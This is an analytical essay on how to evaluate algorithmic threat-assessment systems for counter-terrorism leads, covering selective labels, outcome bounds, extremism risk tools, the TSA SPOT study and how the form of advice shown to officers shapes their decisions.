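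Charges depend on what the law covers and what prosecutors can prove. *Interrater and intra-rater reliability of the VERA-2R tool* (Duits and Kempes, 2023) includes recruiting for a terrorist organisation and financing terrorism among terrorist offences. A system could become very good at predicting charges by recognising fundraisers, without getting any better at recognising attackers. An investigation can also lead to the offence it was meant to detect. If a system flags one of Sageman's sympathisers and an undercover agent then draws him into a plot, the resulting charge will count as a correct prediction.

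Another common measure is whether the police stopped an attack. *Reliability and Validity of Risk Assessment Tools for Violent Extremism* (Brouillette-Alarie, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "convenience" outcome. A man whom police arrest on his way to an attack may be as dangerous as one who carries one out, and the difference may be good police work or luck.

The usefulness of such substitutes depends partly on whether the same factors lead people to hold radical ideas, join a group and commit violence. Critics doubt that they do. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar factors behind radical attitudes and violent behaviour. This finding gives some support for studying the more common outcomes, but a factor that predicts both sympathy and violence may be little help in telling a sympathiser from an attacker.

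Intermediate outcomes are most useful for identifying a bad system. If officers investigate a system's 300 highest-ranked leads and find no weapons, no offences and no reason to keep any file open, the ranking is probably worthless. If they find many of these things, the system is detecting something, though it may not be terrorism.

### Attackers who change their methods

Even a large record of past attackers would become outdated. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”* (International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, 2026) reports at least eleven terrorist and extremist plots in Europe and North America since the beginning of 2025 that involved generative AI. A system trained on the files of the 2017 attackers would have no examples of a suspect consulting a chatbot, and eleven plots are too few for it to learn what such behaviour indicates.

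Suspects' conversations with chatbots may never reach the file. Michael Varga, a former counter-terrorism officer, argues in HSToday's *The Counterterrorism Threat Blind Spot* that the authorities got no warning from private exchanges with chatbots in nearly every recent case he examined. He also believes that chatbots speed up radicalisation by agreeing with users' grievances. A handful of cases cannot establish that, and Varga has a commercial interest, since he developed a product that monitors people's conversations with AI. But his point about missing evidence does not depend on that claim about radicalisation. If suspects once discussed their plans with friends or on public forums and now discuss them with a chatbot, a system that looks for the old signs will miss them, however well it does in a backtest.

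Varga describes a case in which a warning did exist. He says OpenAI's automated systems detected concerning behaviour by the person who later carried out a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, and banned the account, but there was no arrangement for the authorities to act on this. He suggests that threat assessors should routinely ask which AI systems a person uses, how often, and what they discuss. The answers could improve future files, but evaluators cannot add them to old ones.

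The change may be slower than this suggests. Analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, point out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026) that terrorist groups tend to prefer methods that already work. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the last decade. The analysts expect AI to make less skilled attackers modestly more competent, not to produce many more sophisticated attacks.

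Even a modest change could matter for threat assessment. If chatbots make people like Khuram Butt more capable, an assessment of weak capability, like the one that lowered his rating, will be less reassuring than it was in the files a system learned from. But chatbots could also make such people less capable. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) warn in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* that a tool can seem useful to its user when it is ineffective or misleading. Heavy chatbot use might therefore indicate either a dangerous suspect or an incompetent one.

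Evaluators can respond by reporting results for each year separately and giving more weight to recent cases, though this leaves them with even fewer attackers to analyze. The National Research Council committee instead thought that systems that look for known patterns would still be worth having, because terrorists who have to abandon familiar methods for unproven ones are at a disadvantage. That is a reasonable case for keeping such a system, but it doesn't provide a way to measure how well the system works.

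### The tools that human assessors already use

Police, prison and probation staff have faced the same difficulties with structured tools for judging the risk of violent extremism. Most of these tools use *structured professional judgement*, in which the assessor rates a fixed list of indicators, such as grievances or contact with extremists, then weighs them without a prescribed formula to reach an overall judgement. The best known include the Violent Extremism Risk Assessment (VERA, now revised as VERA-2R), the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol (TRAP-18) and the Extremism Risk Guidance (ERG22+).

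Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues searched for every study up to the end of 2021 that had tested such tools and found only 20, covering six tools. The studies had 1,106 participants in total, an average of 58 each, and some were case studies. Every study assessed people after it was already known whether they had become violent.

The most striking result was for TRAP-18, whose ratings had a pooled correlation of 0.62 with violent outcomes (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.77), where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That is strong, but results varied widely between studies. Nearly all the samples in the review also came from public sources such as news articles and biographies. Journalists look much harder for warning signs in the life of someone who has killed people, so these sources probably make attackers look more distinctive than they were before their attacks.

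Such studies can also mislead because attackers make up so much of the sample. Suppose a tool finds 80% of attackers with a false-positive rate of 10%, and researchers test it on 30 attackers and 30 other people. It flags 24 attackers and three others, so 89% of those it flags are attackers. In the queue of 3,000 leads, 7.5% of those it flagged would be attackers.

The evidence on agreement between raters is better than the evidence on prediction. In research settings, agreement ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Only two studies measured agreement in the field, where assessors have less time and messier information. In one of them, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.80.

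Duits and Kempes later tested VERA-2R on 30 people convicted of terrorist offences in the Netherlands. Two trained researchers rated each person from extensive judicial files. Their agreement was generally good to excellent, but low for six indicators. It was 0.97 on whether the person had used or sought extremist material, but only 0.53 on whether the person had planned or prepared violence, which is probably what a threat assessor most wants to know.

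The design may also have made the tool look more reliable than it is. Duits and Kempes told the second rater which source the first had used, and both raters gave an indicator the lowest score if the file did not mention it. In practice, assessors might rely on different documents or disagree about what missing information means. Because all 30 people had convictions, the study could not show whether VERA-2R distinguishes terrorists from harmless people. Duits and Kempes left the tool's other properties, which would include its validity, for a later article.

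RADAR-iTE is a German rule-based tool for assessing the acute risk of Islamist terrorism. Clesle and colleagues (2024) compare it with eight other tools. None of the 20 studies in the review by Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues tested it, so that review provides no evidence for or against its accuracy.

Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not justify recommending one tool over another, and that nobody should base an important security decision on a tool alone. They still consider the tools useful as checklists. Software trained to reproduce VERA-2R ratings would be no better validated than the ratings themselves.

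### Does the argument apply to officers as well?

Much of the argument that such decisions cannot be validated also applies to human judgement. The base-rate arithmetic is the same, so officers who were right 99% of the time would also flag 9,999 harmless people in a population of a million. If a security service cannot run a trial large enough to prove that its software prevents attacks, it cannot run one for its officers either.

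Unaided judgement is not an obviously safe alternative either. Brouillette-Alarie and colleagues cite research from psychology and criminology on the pitfalls of judging risk without structure. They also report that the tools' cost and lack of validation have led some teams to rely purely on professional judgement. These teams may now be using a method with no evidence behind it instead of one with weak evidence.

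Sceptics can reply that officers usually start from something specific. Jonas and Harper give the example of a policeman who sees men repeatedly walk past a shop window as if planning a robbery. He has a reason to question those men and can explain it. Software can wrongly flag 3 million people overnight, far more than he could question. Officers can also notice something entirely new, though they may miss it if all their training concerns older attacks.

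These are good reasons to demand more evidence for software that screens a whole population. The National Research Council committee wrote that a programme must meet a higher standard than "it's better than doing nothing", and warned that even well-managed programmes are likely to produce many false positives. If the evidence is weak, a government can choose not to screen.

A service with 3,000 leads and time for 321 has to put them in some order, even if that is only the order in which they arrived. For this kind of decision, the committee's standard was to use data mining when it leads to better decisions than human judgement alone. There are too few attacks for a service to test this fully, but it could test it partly with simulated cases.

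## Whether past decisions can serve as the answer key

A service's real files contain many more cases than evaluators could invent. Evaluators could compare a new system's advice with the officers' decisions in those files, or with what happened afterwards. Both methods have the *selective labels* problem, in which a decision determines which outcomes anyone observes.

If officers arrest a suspect, or he notices them monitoring him, nobody learns what he would have done if left alone. If they close a lead and no attack follows, the suspect may have been harmless, or he may have planned an attack and given up. The result also depends on when evaluators look. An evaluator who checked Salman Abedi's file one or even two years after it was closed would have counted the closure as correct.

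*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court finds out whether someone will miss a hearing only if the judge releases them. In child protection, by contrast, some outcomes, such as a placement in foster care, appear only among families that staff chose to investigate, as *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) points out.

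Terrorism files contain two kinds of evidence that someone was a threat. Completed attacks come mainly from people whom officers left alone, while evidence of a plot comes mainly from people they investigated. An evaluator who labels both "real threat" is mixing two different measurements.

### Copying past errors

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a service received 1,000 leads. Officers investigated 200 and closed the other 800, but two people from the closed leads later carried out attacks.

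If evaluators use the officers' decisions as the answer key, a system that matches the officers on all 1,000 leads scores 100%, even though it misses both attackers. A second system might investigate both attackers but close 100 of the 200 leads that the officers investigated. It would disagree with the officers on 102 leads and score 89.8%. If those 100 people were harmless, the second system is much better despite its lower score.

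Developers can avoid copying the officers' decisions by training the system on what investigations found. But *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains that a system trained this way learns P(Y | X, D = 1), the probability that a lead is a real threat (Y) given the recorded facts (X) and officers' decision to investigate it (D = 1). The service needs P(Y | X), which also covers leads that officers chose not to investigate.

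The difference can be large. Say that 150 of the 1,000 people had travelled to a war zone, and officers investigated all 150. They investigated only 50 of the other 850, each because of something that the database does not record, such as a worried letter from a relative. They found plots among 6 of the 150 travellers (4%) and 5 of the 50 others (10%). A system trained on these 200 cases would rate people who stayed at home as more than twice as dangerous as people who went to a war zone. If the service ran it on all 850 people who stayed at home, the system would predict 85 plots.

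### How much the record leaves open

If the service followed the new system and closed those 100 leads, it could miss anywhere from 0 to 100 more threats. It would miss none if all 100 people would have done nothing, and 100 if every one of them would have carried out an attack had officers not intervened. The upper figure is absurd, but data on decisions and later attacks alone cannot rule it out, because officers intervened in all 100 cases.

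The lowest and highest values that fit the data, which statisticians call *bounds*, are 0 and 100 extra missed threats here. If officers would also have stopped the two attackers on the system's advice, the overall result ranges from two fewer missed threats to 98 more.

The width of this range depends on how often the system would close a lead that officers investigated, which here is 100 times in 1,000, or 10%. (The same figure in the Dane County bail trial was 9.4%.) A system that would close only five of the 200 could add at most five missed threats, even if it was wrong about all five. A cautious service could therefore begin with a system that rarely advises closing leads its officers would investigate.

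To narrow the range any further, evaluators have to assume something:

| Added assumption | Extra threats missed among the 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100 |
| The 100 are at least as risky as the leads officers closed | 0.25 to 100 |
| No more than 20 of the 1,000 leads are real threats | 0 to 18 |
| Investigators find every real threat, and they found 3 among the 100 | 0 to 3 |
| The 100 are exactly as risky as closed leads with the same recorded facts | About 0.25 |

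The 0.25 comes from the closed leads, where there were two attacks in 800. The 18 is the limit of 20 minus the two attackers among the closed leads. The lowest value in the fourth row is 0 because the people behind the three plots might have given up on their own.

The last assumption is attractive because it gives a single answer, but it is the hardest to defend. It has two parts, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls "missing at random" and "overlap". Missing at random means that, among leads with the same recorded facts, the officers' choice of which to investigate was unrelated to the real risk. Overlap means that, for every kind of lead, officers investigated some and closed others. When decision-makers saw information that is not in the data, the paper offers only bounds rather than a single answer.

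Both parts fail in the invented service. Its officers investigated 50 people who had stayed at home, and did so because of letters missing from the database, so those 50 were probably riskier than their database records suggest. The officers also investigated every traveller, so there are no travellers with closed cases to compare them with. The range of 0 to 3 is more believable if the investigations were thorough.

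Better decision records would help. If officers entered the relative's letter in the database, evaluators could compare the 50 people with others who had prompted similar letters.

### A security score from the Vietnam War

If past decisions followed a fixed formula, unrecorded information did not influence them, but overlap becomes a much bigger problem. *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2024) addresses this problem in a reanalysis of the Hamlet Evaluation System, which the US military used in Vietnam to rate the security of each region. Like a terrorism threat assessment tool, the system turned a large amount of information into a score that people used to decide where to act.

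A joint civilian and military agency collected 169 military, political and socioeconomic indicators every quarter. The system condensed them into 20 sub-scores from 1 to 5, covering subjects such as enemy military activity and public health. It then combined these in three rounds using decision tables, which list the result for each combination of two or three scores. Scores of 2 and 3, for example, gave a 2. The first round produced six scores, the second produced three (for military, political and socioeconomic conditions), and the third produced a final score from 1 to 5.

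A region with a score of 1 was supposed to get the highest priority for air strikes, and a region with a 5 the lowest. Air force commanders made the decisions and also considered other factors. In the last quarter of 1969 they targeted 1,024 of the 1,954 regions.

Jia and colleagues asked whether different decision tables would have led to better results in January 1970, as measured by safety, the economy and civic society in each region. They kept the structure of the system and changed only the tables.

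Two regions with the same 20 sub-scores always received the same final score, so nobody could compare regions that were alike in every recorded way, some rated 2 and others rated 3, to see which fared better. Jia and colleagues had to extrapolate, using a statistical model that assumes similar regions would respond similarly. They varied how far the model extrapolated and got broadly consistent results, but no amount of data collected under the same fixed rule could fully check the assumption.

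A security service could create this problem for itself. If officers always follow a new system, their decisions will also follow a fixed rule, and the next evaluators will have no comparable cases. Some disagreement between officers and the system makes later evaluation easier.

#### Protecting subgroups

A new scoring rule can improve the average result while making some regions worse off. Jia and colleagues illustrate this with two policies. The first improves results by 4 points for half the population and worsens them by 2 points for the other half. The second improves results by 1 point for everyone. Both have an average benefit of 1 point, but the first leaves half the population worse off.

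They call this percentage the *average conditional risk*. They then searched for the decision tables with the best expected results while keeping the risk, averaged over the uncertainty in their estimates, below a limit such as 10%.

The limit discourages changes whose effects are very uncertain. In another example, the estimated benefit for one group is 10, with a standard deviation of 10, so the change has about a 16% chance of harming that group. The estimated benefit for a second group is only 1, but the standard deviation is about 0.3, so the chance of harm is below 0.1%. Without a limit, the best policy would change the treatment of both groups, but a strict limit would favour changing it only for the second.

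In simulations with little or noisy data, a limit of about 5% gave better average results than no limit, probably because it stopped the method from reacting to flukes. The limit would still allow some groups to lose, and it cannot protect an unusual person within a group that gains on average. A service using the method on suspects would also have to decide which groups to examine.

#### Pessimism and military factors

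Jia and colleagues found that the original system rated regions as less secure than it should have and gave too much weight to military factors. Their revised tables rated most regions as more secure and gave more weight to social and economic conditions. Results for political factors depended on which outcome they were trying to improve.

A score was "too pessimistic" if the region would have been better off with a higher one, even though the region may have been just as dangerous as the score implied. Low scores made air strikes more likely, and an earlier study by Dell and Querubin had found that the strikes increased insurgent activity. Jia and colleagues were therefore testing the scores' consequences rather than their accuracy. The distinction also matters for suspects, since a system might correctly identify an angry young man as a risk, and a heavy-handed police visit might then make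 him more dangerous.

The finding is a plausible account of what went wrong, but it is much weaker evidence than a trial would provide. No commander ever used the revised tables, and the outcomes cover only a few months. The measures of safety, economy and civic society also came partly from the Hamlet system's own data, so mistakes in its surveys could have affected both the scores and the outcomes.

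### Lenient officers, strict officers and thresholds

Some officers investigate more readily than others, so evaluators can learn what happens when leads that stricter officers would have investigated are closed instead. Suppose a service assigns leads to two teams by rota, so that both get a similar mix. Of every 1,000 leads, the strict team investigates 200 and the lenient team investigates 100, and each closes the rest. If, per 1,000 leads assigned, two attacks follow from leads the strict team closed and five from leads the lenient team closed, then closing another 100 leads results in about three more attacks.

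This is close to the missing answer about the new system, but the extra leads that the lenient team closes may not be the ones the system would close, and the lenient team may be worse at its job. With so few attacks, two against five, the difference could also easily be due to chance.

*Aviation Security* (2013), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), found large differences in strictness among officers who watched airport queues for suspicious behaviour. The 2,199 officers in its analysis referred between 0 and 26 passengers each for extra screening per 160 hours worked, with an average of 1.6. The airport where an officer worked explained more of this variation than any other factor GAO examined. Officials suggested that airports differ in their passengers, airlines and local police. An officer who seems strict may therefore just work somewhere with more to find, so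 a fair comparison needs a rota that gives officers similar passengers.

Dell and Querubin instead compared Vietnamese regions just above and just below a threshold in the security score. These regions were very similar, but commanders were less likely to order air strikes on those just above the threshold. Comparing cases near a threshold therefore partly addresses the overlap problem.

A service could do the same if its system recommended investigating any lead with a score of 60 or more. Evaluators could compare leads that scored 59 with leads that scored 60. The comparison would show whether 60 is a sensible threshold, but little about leads that scored 20 or 95. It would also fail if officers could change an entry to raise the score of a lead that worried them to 60 or more.

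### Review by experts who do not know the outcome

Evaluators can also ask experienced officers to reassess old files. These reviewers should see only what the service knew on the decision date, not what officers decided or what happened next. If they know that someone later carried out an attack, they may find warning signs in that person's file that they would have overlooked in anyone else's.

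In the invented service, the most useful files to review would be the 102 on which the system and the officers disagreed. Evaluators should mix them with files on which they agreed, so that reviewers cannot guess why a file was included. Three or more people should judge each file independently, because single raters were so inconsistent in Marcoci and colleagues' study of intelligence reports.

Hiding the outcome from reviewers can be hard. Almost any MI5 officer would recognise Abedi's file, even with his name removed. Reviewers from another country's service might not recognise a less famous case, but they would also know less about local conditions.

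The reviewers do not know the truth either, so evaluators need some reason to trust their agreement. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* offers one for types of case where people consistently make the same decision, which leaves the outcomes for the whole type missing. It proposes using the experts' judgement as the answer for those cases and observed outcomes for all the others.

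*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) tested combining expert judgements with outcomes in simulations, where the results could be compared with the true answers. The simulations included a version of the selective labels problem found in child maltreatment hotlines, where outcomes are visible only for the calls that staff decide to follow up. The combined method worked best in every simulation except the one that represented the conditions under which it fails.

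The experts may all make the same mistake, which is a serious risk in a service where everyone has had similar training. If three reviewers found Abedi's lack of contacts as reassuring as MI5 did in 2014, they would all agree with the decision to close his case. Their agreement would show that the decision was reasonable by the service's standards, but not that he was harmless.

Disagreement among the reviewers may be more informative. If they split on 60 of the 100 disputed leads, evaluators have good reason to stop treating the original decisions as correct.

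### Checking a random sample

Checking some leads at random, whatever their scores, is the most direct way to find out what officers and a system are both missing. The invented service could draw 50 of its 800 closed leads and investigate them properly. Because the sample is random, the results apply to all 800, within a margin of error.

Random checks leave a wide margin of error when threats are rare. If investigators checked 50 of the 800 leads and found no threats, there could still be as many as 45 among the 800, at 95% confidence. They would have to check 400 and find none to lower that limit to four. Random checks are therefore better for measuring more common problems, such as closed files with an obvious unanswered question, than for counting future attackers.

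They also work only for checking leads that would otherwise be closed. Investigating a few extra leads puts nobody in danger, though it intrudes on people who have given the service little reason for suspicion. To find out whether the 100 disputed leads were safe to close, the service would have to leave some of them uninvestigated, which it could consider only for the least worrying.

#### The SPOT study

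The largest test of this kind in security work concerned Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques (SPOT), the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) programme behind the referral rates above. SPOT used a paper checklist, not software, but it worked like a risk score. Officers gave passengers points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers with enough points had to go through extra screening, with a conversation and a bag search, and those with still more points also met a police officer.

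By October 2010 TSA had records of 247,630 referrals, but according to the Department of Homeland Security's *SPOT Referral Report Validation Study Final Report Volume II* (2011), all of them concerned passengers whom officers had stopped. The data therefore could not show how many passengers with forged documents had passed unnoticed.

The department therefore commissioned a comparison with random selection. Between December 2009 and October 2010, officers at 43 airports screened 71,589 passengers under a random protocol. The researchers compared these passengers with 23,265 whom officers referred for their behaviour at the same airports in the same months. The study defined "high-risk" travellers as people knowingly trying to defeat airport security, and used four measures to identify them: arrest, possession of seriously prohibited or illegal items, possession of fraudulent documents,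 and a combined measure that counted any of these three outcomes.

In testimony published by the House Science Committee, the department reported that SPOT was nine times more likely than random screening to identify a high-risk traveller, but GAO reported that the advantage ranged from 4 to 52 times depending on the measure. TSA claimed that the study showed "a scientifically valid basis" for the programme.

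GAO's most damaging criticism concerned arrests. Passengers referred for their behaviour already had enough points for extra screening, while randomly selected passengers usually started with few or none. Both groups needed the same total before officers called the police, so the behaviour group was more likely to meet a police officer, which had to happen before anyone could be arrested.

The reasons for arrest also differed. All the randomly selected passengers whom police arrested had fraudulent documents or prohibited or illegal items. Most of those arrested after a behaviour referral were arrested for something else, such as an outstanding warrant or public drunkenness. A randomly selected passenger might also have had an outstanding warrant, but was less likely to be checked for one.

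GAO noted that, with arrests excluded, the study had found SPOT only "slightly more likely" than random selection to identify passengers with fraudulent documents or prohibited items. That is hard to reconcile with an advantage of at least four times. Both rates may have been so low that even a fourfold difference was small in absolute terms, but the public version of GAO's report omits the detailed findings.

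There were several other problems:

- **Officers knew who was in which group.** They may have searched randomly selected passengers less carefully because they expected to find nothing. The contractor trained them to screen everyone identically, but could not make sure that they did.
- **The timing was uneven.** Officers screened 61% of the random passengers between July and September 2010, but made only 33% of the behaviour referrals in those months. Summer travellers may differ from winter ones.
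- **The selection was not always random.** At one airport, officers called out numbers that seemed random to them, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. The contractor visited only 17 of the 43 airports to check, nine of them in the last two months.
- **The airports were not representative.** The contractor had proposed a sample of 143 airports, but TSA used those whose local managers agreed to take part.

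One mistake would have worked against SPOT. Some airports left certain types of passenger out of random selection because local officials thought it unreasonable to search them. GAO considered these passengers potentially lower-risk, so leaving them out would have made random selection look better than it was.

Homeland Security had concluded that the study's limitations were minimal. It rejected GAO's recommendation to limit funding for the programme, which had cost about $900 million since 2007, and argued that a panel of outside advisers had accepted the main result. GAO replied that the panel had not received the data or the full report, and that several members doubted the conclusions. GAO's argument is stronger. SPOT may well have performed better than random selection, but how much better is unknown.

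Even a perfect comparison would not have shown that SPOT could find terrorists. In a later two-year period, about 61,000 referrals at 49 airports led to 365 arrests. TSA officials said they rarely, if ever, learned whether a case they had forwarded was connected to terrorism.

GAO also tested the individual signs on the checklist and found that 20 of 41 were, on at least one measure, more common among passengers who turned out not to be high-risk. These results need caution too, because they come from a database that GAO itself considered unreliable and that covers only passengers whom officers had stopped. If officers refer passengers for either one strong sign or several weak ones, stopped passengers with a weak sign will be less likely than other stopped passengers to have the strong one. The weak sign can then appear to indicate lower risk even if it slightly raises the risk among passengers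 in general.

#### Random checks on leads

A service that checks closed leads could avoid most of SPOT's mistakes. A computer, not an officer, should draw the sample evenly throughout the year. The sampled leads should enter the ordinary queue unmarked, so that investigators do not know which ones were randomly selected. Every lead in the comparison should go through the same checks before anyone decides whether to take it further. To limit the intrusion, the service could search its own databases first and use surveillance or interviews only if the search turned up a specific reason to do so.

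## Whether the way options are presented changes the decision

Even if those checks show that a system's estimates are sound, a service still has to choose how to present them to officers. It can show the same estimate as a warning, a number or an instruction, and officers may act differently on each.

Take an invented lead. A shopkeeper reports that a customer, L., praised a recent attack and asked when the nearby market is busiest. The system checks the databases and puts the chance that he is a real threat at 2%. It could present its advice in at least six forms:

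| Form of advice | What the officer might see | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | "Review this lead" | How great the risk is |
| Score | "2% chance of a real threat" | What to do about it |
| Ranked list | "Lead 41 of 300" | Whether even lead 1 is dangerous |
| One recommended action | "Close" | What the alternatives were |
| Several actions with consequences | The likely results of closing, monitoring and intervening | Which results matter most |
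| Competing explanations | Evidence for and against "planning an attack", "angry talk" and "wants a market stall" | An overall answer |

The best form of output depends partly on the user's job. A manager allocating investigators needs a ranking, while a border officer with a long queue may have time only for a flag. But a flag leaves a lot undecided, as it did in Abedi's case.

### An option missing from the screen

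To compare possible actions, an officer needs some idea of how bad each result would be. The losses below are invented and have no particular unit. The expected loss is the average loss over many leads like this one. For monitoring, it is 0.98 × 3 + 0.02 × 300 = 8.94.

| Action | Loss if L. is harmless | Loss if L. is a real threat | Expected loss at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 0 | 1,000 | 20 |
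| Monitor | 3 | 300 | 8.94 |
| Intervene | 40 | 50 | 40.2 |

Monitoring is clearly the best option. But if the system offers only "close" or "intervene", the officer compares an expected loss of 20 for closing with 40.2 for intervening, and closes the lead. This more than doubles the expected loss compared with monitoring. Her reasoning and the 2% estimate are both sound, so a backtest of the system's estimates would not reveal the problem.

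With two actions, the choice depends on whether the chance of a real threat, *p*, is above a threshold. Closing has an expected loss of 1,000*p*, and intervening has one of 40(1 − *p*) + 50*p*. They are equal when 950*p* = 40(1 − *p*), which gives:

*threshold = needless harm ÷ (needless harm + harm prevented) = 40 ÷ (40 + 950) = 4.0%*

Needless harm is the extra loss from intervening against a harmless person, and harm prevented is the loss avoided by intervening against a real threat. The threshold depends only on the ratio between them. Here harm prevented is about 24 times needless harm, which puts the threshold at 4%, and multiplying every loss by ten would not change it.

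By the same calculation, the threshold between closing and monitoring is 0.43%, and the threshold between monitoring and intervening is 12.9%.

| Chance of a real threat | Best of the three actions | Best if monitoring is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.43% | Close | Close |
| 0.43% to 4.0% | Monitor | Close |
| 4.0% to 12.9% | Monitor | Intervene |
| Above 12.9% | Intervene | Intervene |

Leaving out the monitoring option therefore makes officers too lenient with some people and too harsh with others. This conclusion comes from arithmetic, not an experiment, and an experienced officer might monitor L. even if the screen didn't list that option. Only a trial could show how often officers would do this.

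The losses also change with the workload. If watching L. means dropping someone more dangerous, the loss from monitoring a harmless man is much greater than 3. MI5 had to consider this kind of trade-off when it suspended its investigation of Butt.

### Who sets the losses

The losses have no established correct values, and modest changes to them can alter the decision. If a missed attack were assigned a loss of 2,000 instead of 1,000, the threshold between closing and intervening would fall to about 2%, and the two options would have about the same expected loss in L.'s case. Halving the harm of a needless intervention would have almost the same effect.

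A system that issues flags needs a threshold, and every threshold implies a ratio between the harm prevented by a justified intervention and the harm done by a needless one. Flagging people for intervention at 10% makes sense only if the first harm is about nine times the second. A supplier might have picked 10% simply because it produced a manageable number of flags, and would then have made a moral judgement for the service, perhaps without anyone noticing.

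Individual officers should not set the losses either, because two of them could then treat identical suspects differently. The service's leaders are better placed to set them, but they have an incentive to overweight missed attacks, because the public will blame them for one and will probably never hear about a needless visit to a harmless man. Ministers or an independent oversight body should therefore approve the figures, or at least the ratio between them. Any service that closes some leads and pursues others already makes this trade-off, though those approving the figures may find it distasteful to put a number on a death.

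### Recommending an answer or supplying information

How much a recommendation influences experienced professionals is easier to study outside security work. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested 32 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to decide where to land when they could not, or should not, continue to their destination. The researchers gave each pilot one of four displays:

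- **Recommendations:** when an emergency occurred, the system suggested up to three airports.
- **Continuous support:** throughout the flight, the system highlighted possible problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, but never recommended one.
- **Both:** the system highlighted problems during the flight and recommended airports in an emergency.
- **Neither:** pilots saw the same facts about the airports without highlights or recommendations.

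One of the three scenarios tested whether pilots would notice a problem with the system's recommendation. On a flight from Egypt to Hamburg, the pilots learned that Hamburg's airport had closed. The system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, but it did not account for traffic, and many other flights would be going there too. The researchers counted how many pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

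| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |

Only the difference between pilots given recommendations and pilots given neither was statistically significant (p = 0.02 in a one-sided test). Each group had only eight pilots, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The best estimate is that recommendations made the mistake six times as likely, but the 95% confidence interval runs from slightly less likely to 39 times as likely.

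The pilots' think-aloud comments make the result more convincing. The two pilots in the recommendations group who thought of the traffic had both ignored the system's suggestions and worked out their own options.

Highlights could also mislead pilots. The system marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots found this hard to ignore even though they considered the runway safe. An advisory system that shows a suspect's foreign travel in red could have a similar effect, even without making a recommendation.

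Pilots did not clearly decide faster with recommendations than with continuous support. In a scenario with a sick passenger, pilots who had both recommendations and continuous support decided about 82 seconds sooner than pilots who had only recommendations, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.073). Many of the pilots with both had already chosen an airport in case of an emergency, so the recommendation just confirmed their plan. In threat assessment, the equivalent would be a system that points out gaps and changes in a suspect's file as it grows, long before anyone has to make an urgent decision. This could suit an MI5 investigator, but not a border officer who meets a traveller for the first time.

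Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, got a more favourable result for recommendations a year later. They recruited 35 clinicians, mostly surgeons and emergency doctors, from six American healthcare organisations, and analysed the decisions of 34. In each of 12 simulated cases of injured children, based on real cases, the clinicians decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They listened to a recording of the findings and had to finish within 30 seconds of its end.

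Each clinician did three cases without help and three with a display that summarised the findings and highlighted the abnormal ones. In the other six, the same display also recommended what to do once the recording had ended. The researchers scripted these recommendations so that nine of every 12 were right.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
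| Information and recommendations, against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Information alone, against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Information and recommendations, against information alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

An odds ratio of 1.80 would raise a person's accuracy from 55% to about 69%, a large improvement given that the advice was wrong a quarter of the time. But the study could not establish whether recommendations add anything to a good summary (last row).

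Answers that clinicians gave before the recording ended, and did not change later, were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations and 55% of the time in those with information alone, even though the two displays were identical up to that point. Part of the gap arises because an early mistake that a clinician corrected after seeing a recommendation is not counted among these answers. The rest is probably due to chance or a difference between the cases, and it makes the recommendations look more useful than they were.

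In 134 of the 408 decisions that came with a recommendation, the clinician had moved on before it appeared. After seeing a wrong recommendation, clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one only twice, whereas correct recommendations led them to fix 15 mistakes.

Timing might explain why the pilots fared worse. Most of the clinicians had already formed a view before they saw the recommendation, while pilots in the recommendations group saw the suggested airports as soon as they opened the system. But the tasks were very different, and the pilots' scenario contained a deliberate trap. A security service could test the effect of timing by showing some officers the advice at once and others only after they had recorded a first opinion.

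Neither study involved security staff. The closest experiments, with airport officers and Homeland Security analysts, found no clear effect of a fuller display on performance.

### Evidence for and against each explanation

The computer scientist Tim Miller makes the most developed argument against recommendations in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). He imagines two friends, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the answer. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most advisory systems resemble Bluster. If a system recommends closing L.'s lead and the officer disagrees, the system has little more to offer, because its explanation covers only its own answer.

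Miller bases his case on how people make good decisions. When something puzzles them, they think of a few possible explanations and look for evidence to test them. Experts often find the likely explanations by intuition, and the best then try to prove themselves wrong. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixated on one diagnosis did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The most successful trainees settled on a diagnosis early and then looked for evidence against it.

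A recommendation interrupts this process by supplying a conclusion at the start. People may then accept it too readily, which is automation bias, or reject it and get no help with the alternatives. Miller therefore wants systems to rule out unlikely explanations, let the user choose which of the rest to examine, and show the evidence for and against each. He calls this "evaluative AI". In L.'s case, if the officer asked about the market stall, the system could report that L. registered a business in March, which supports that explanation, and that he has never bought any stock, which counts against it.

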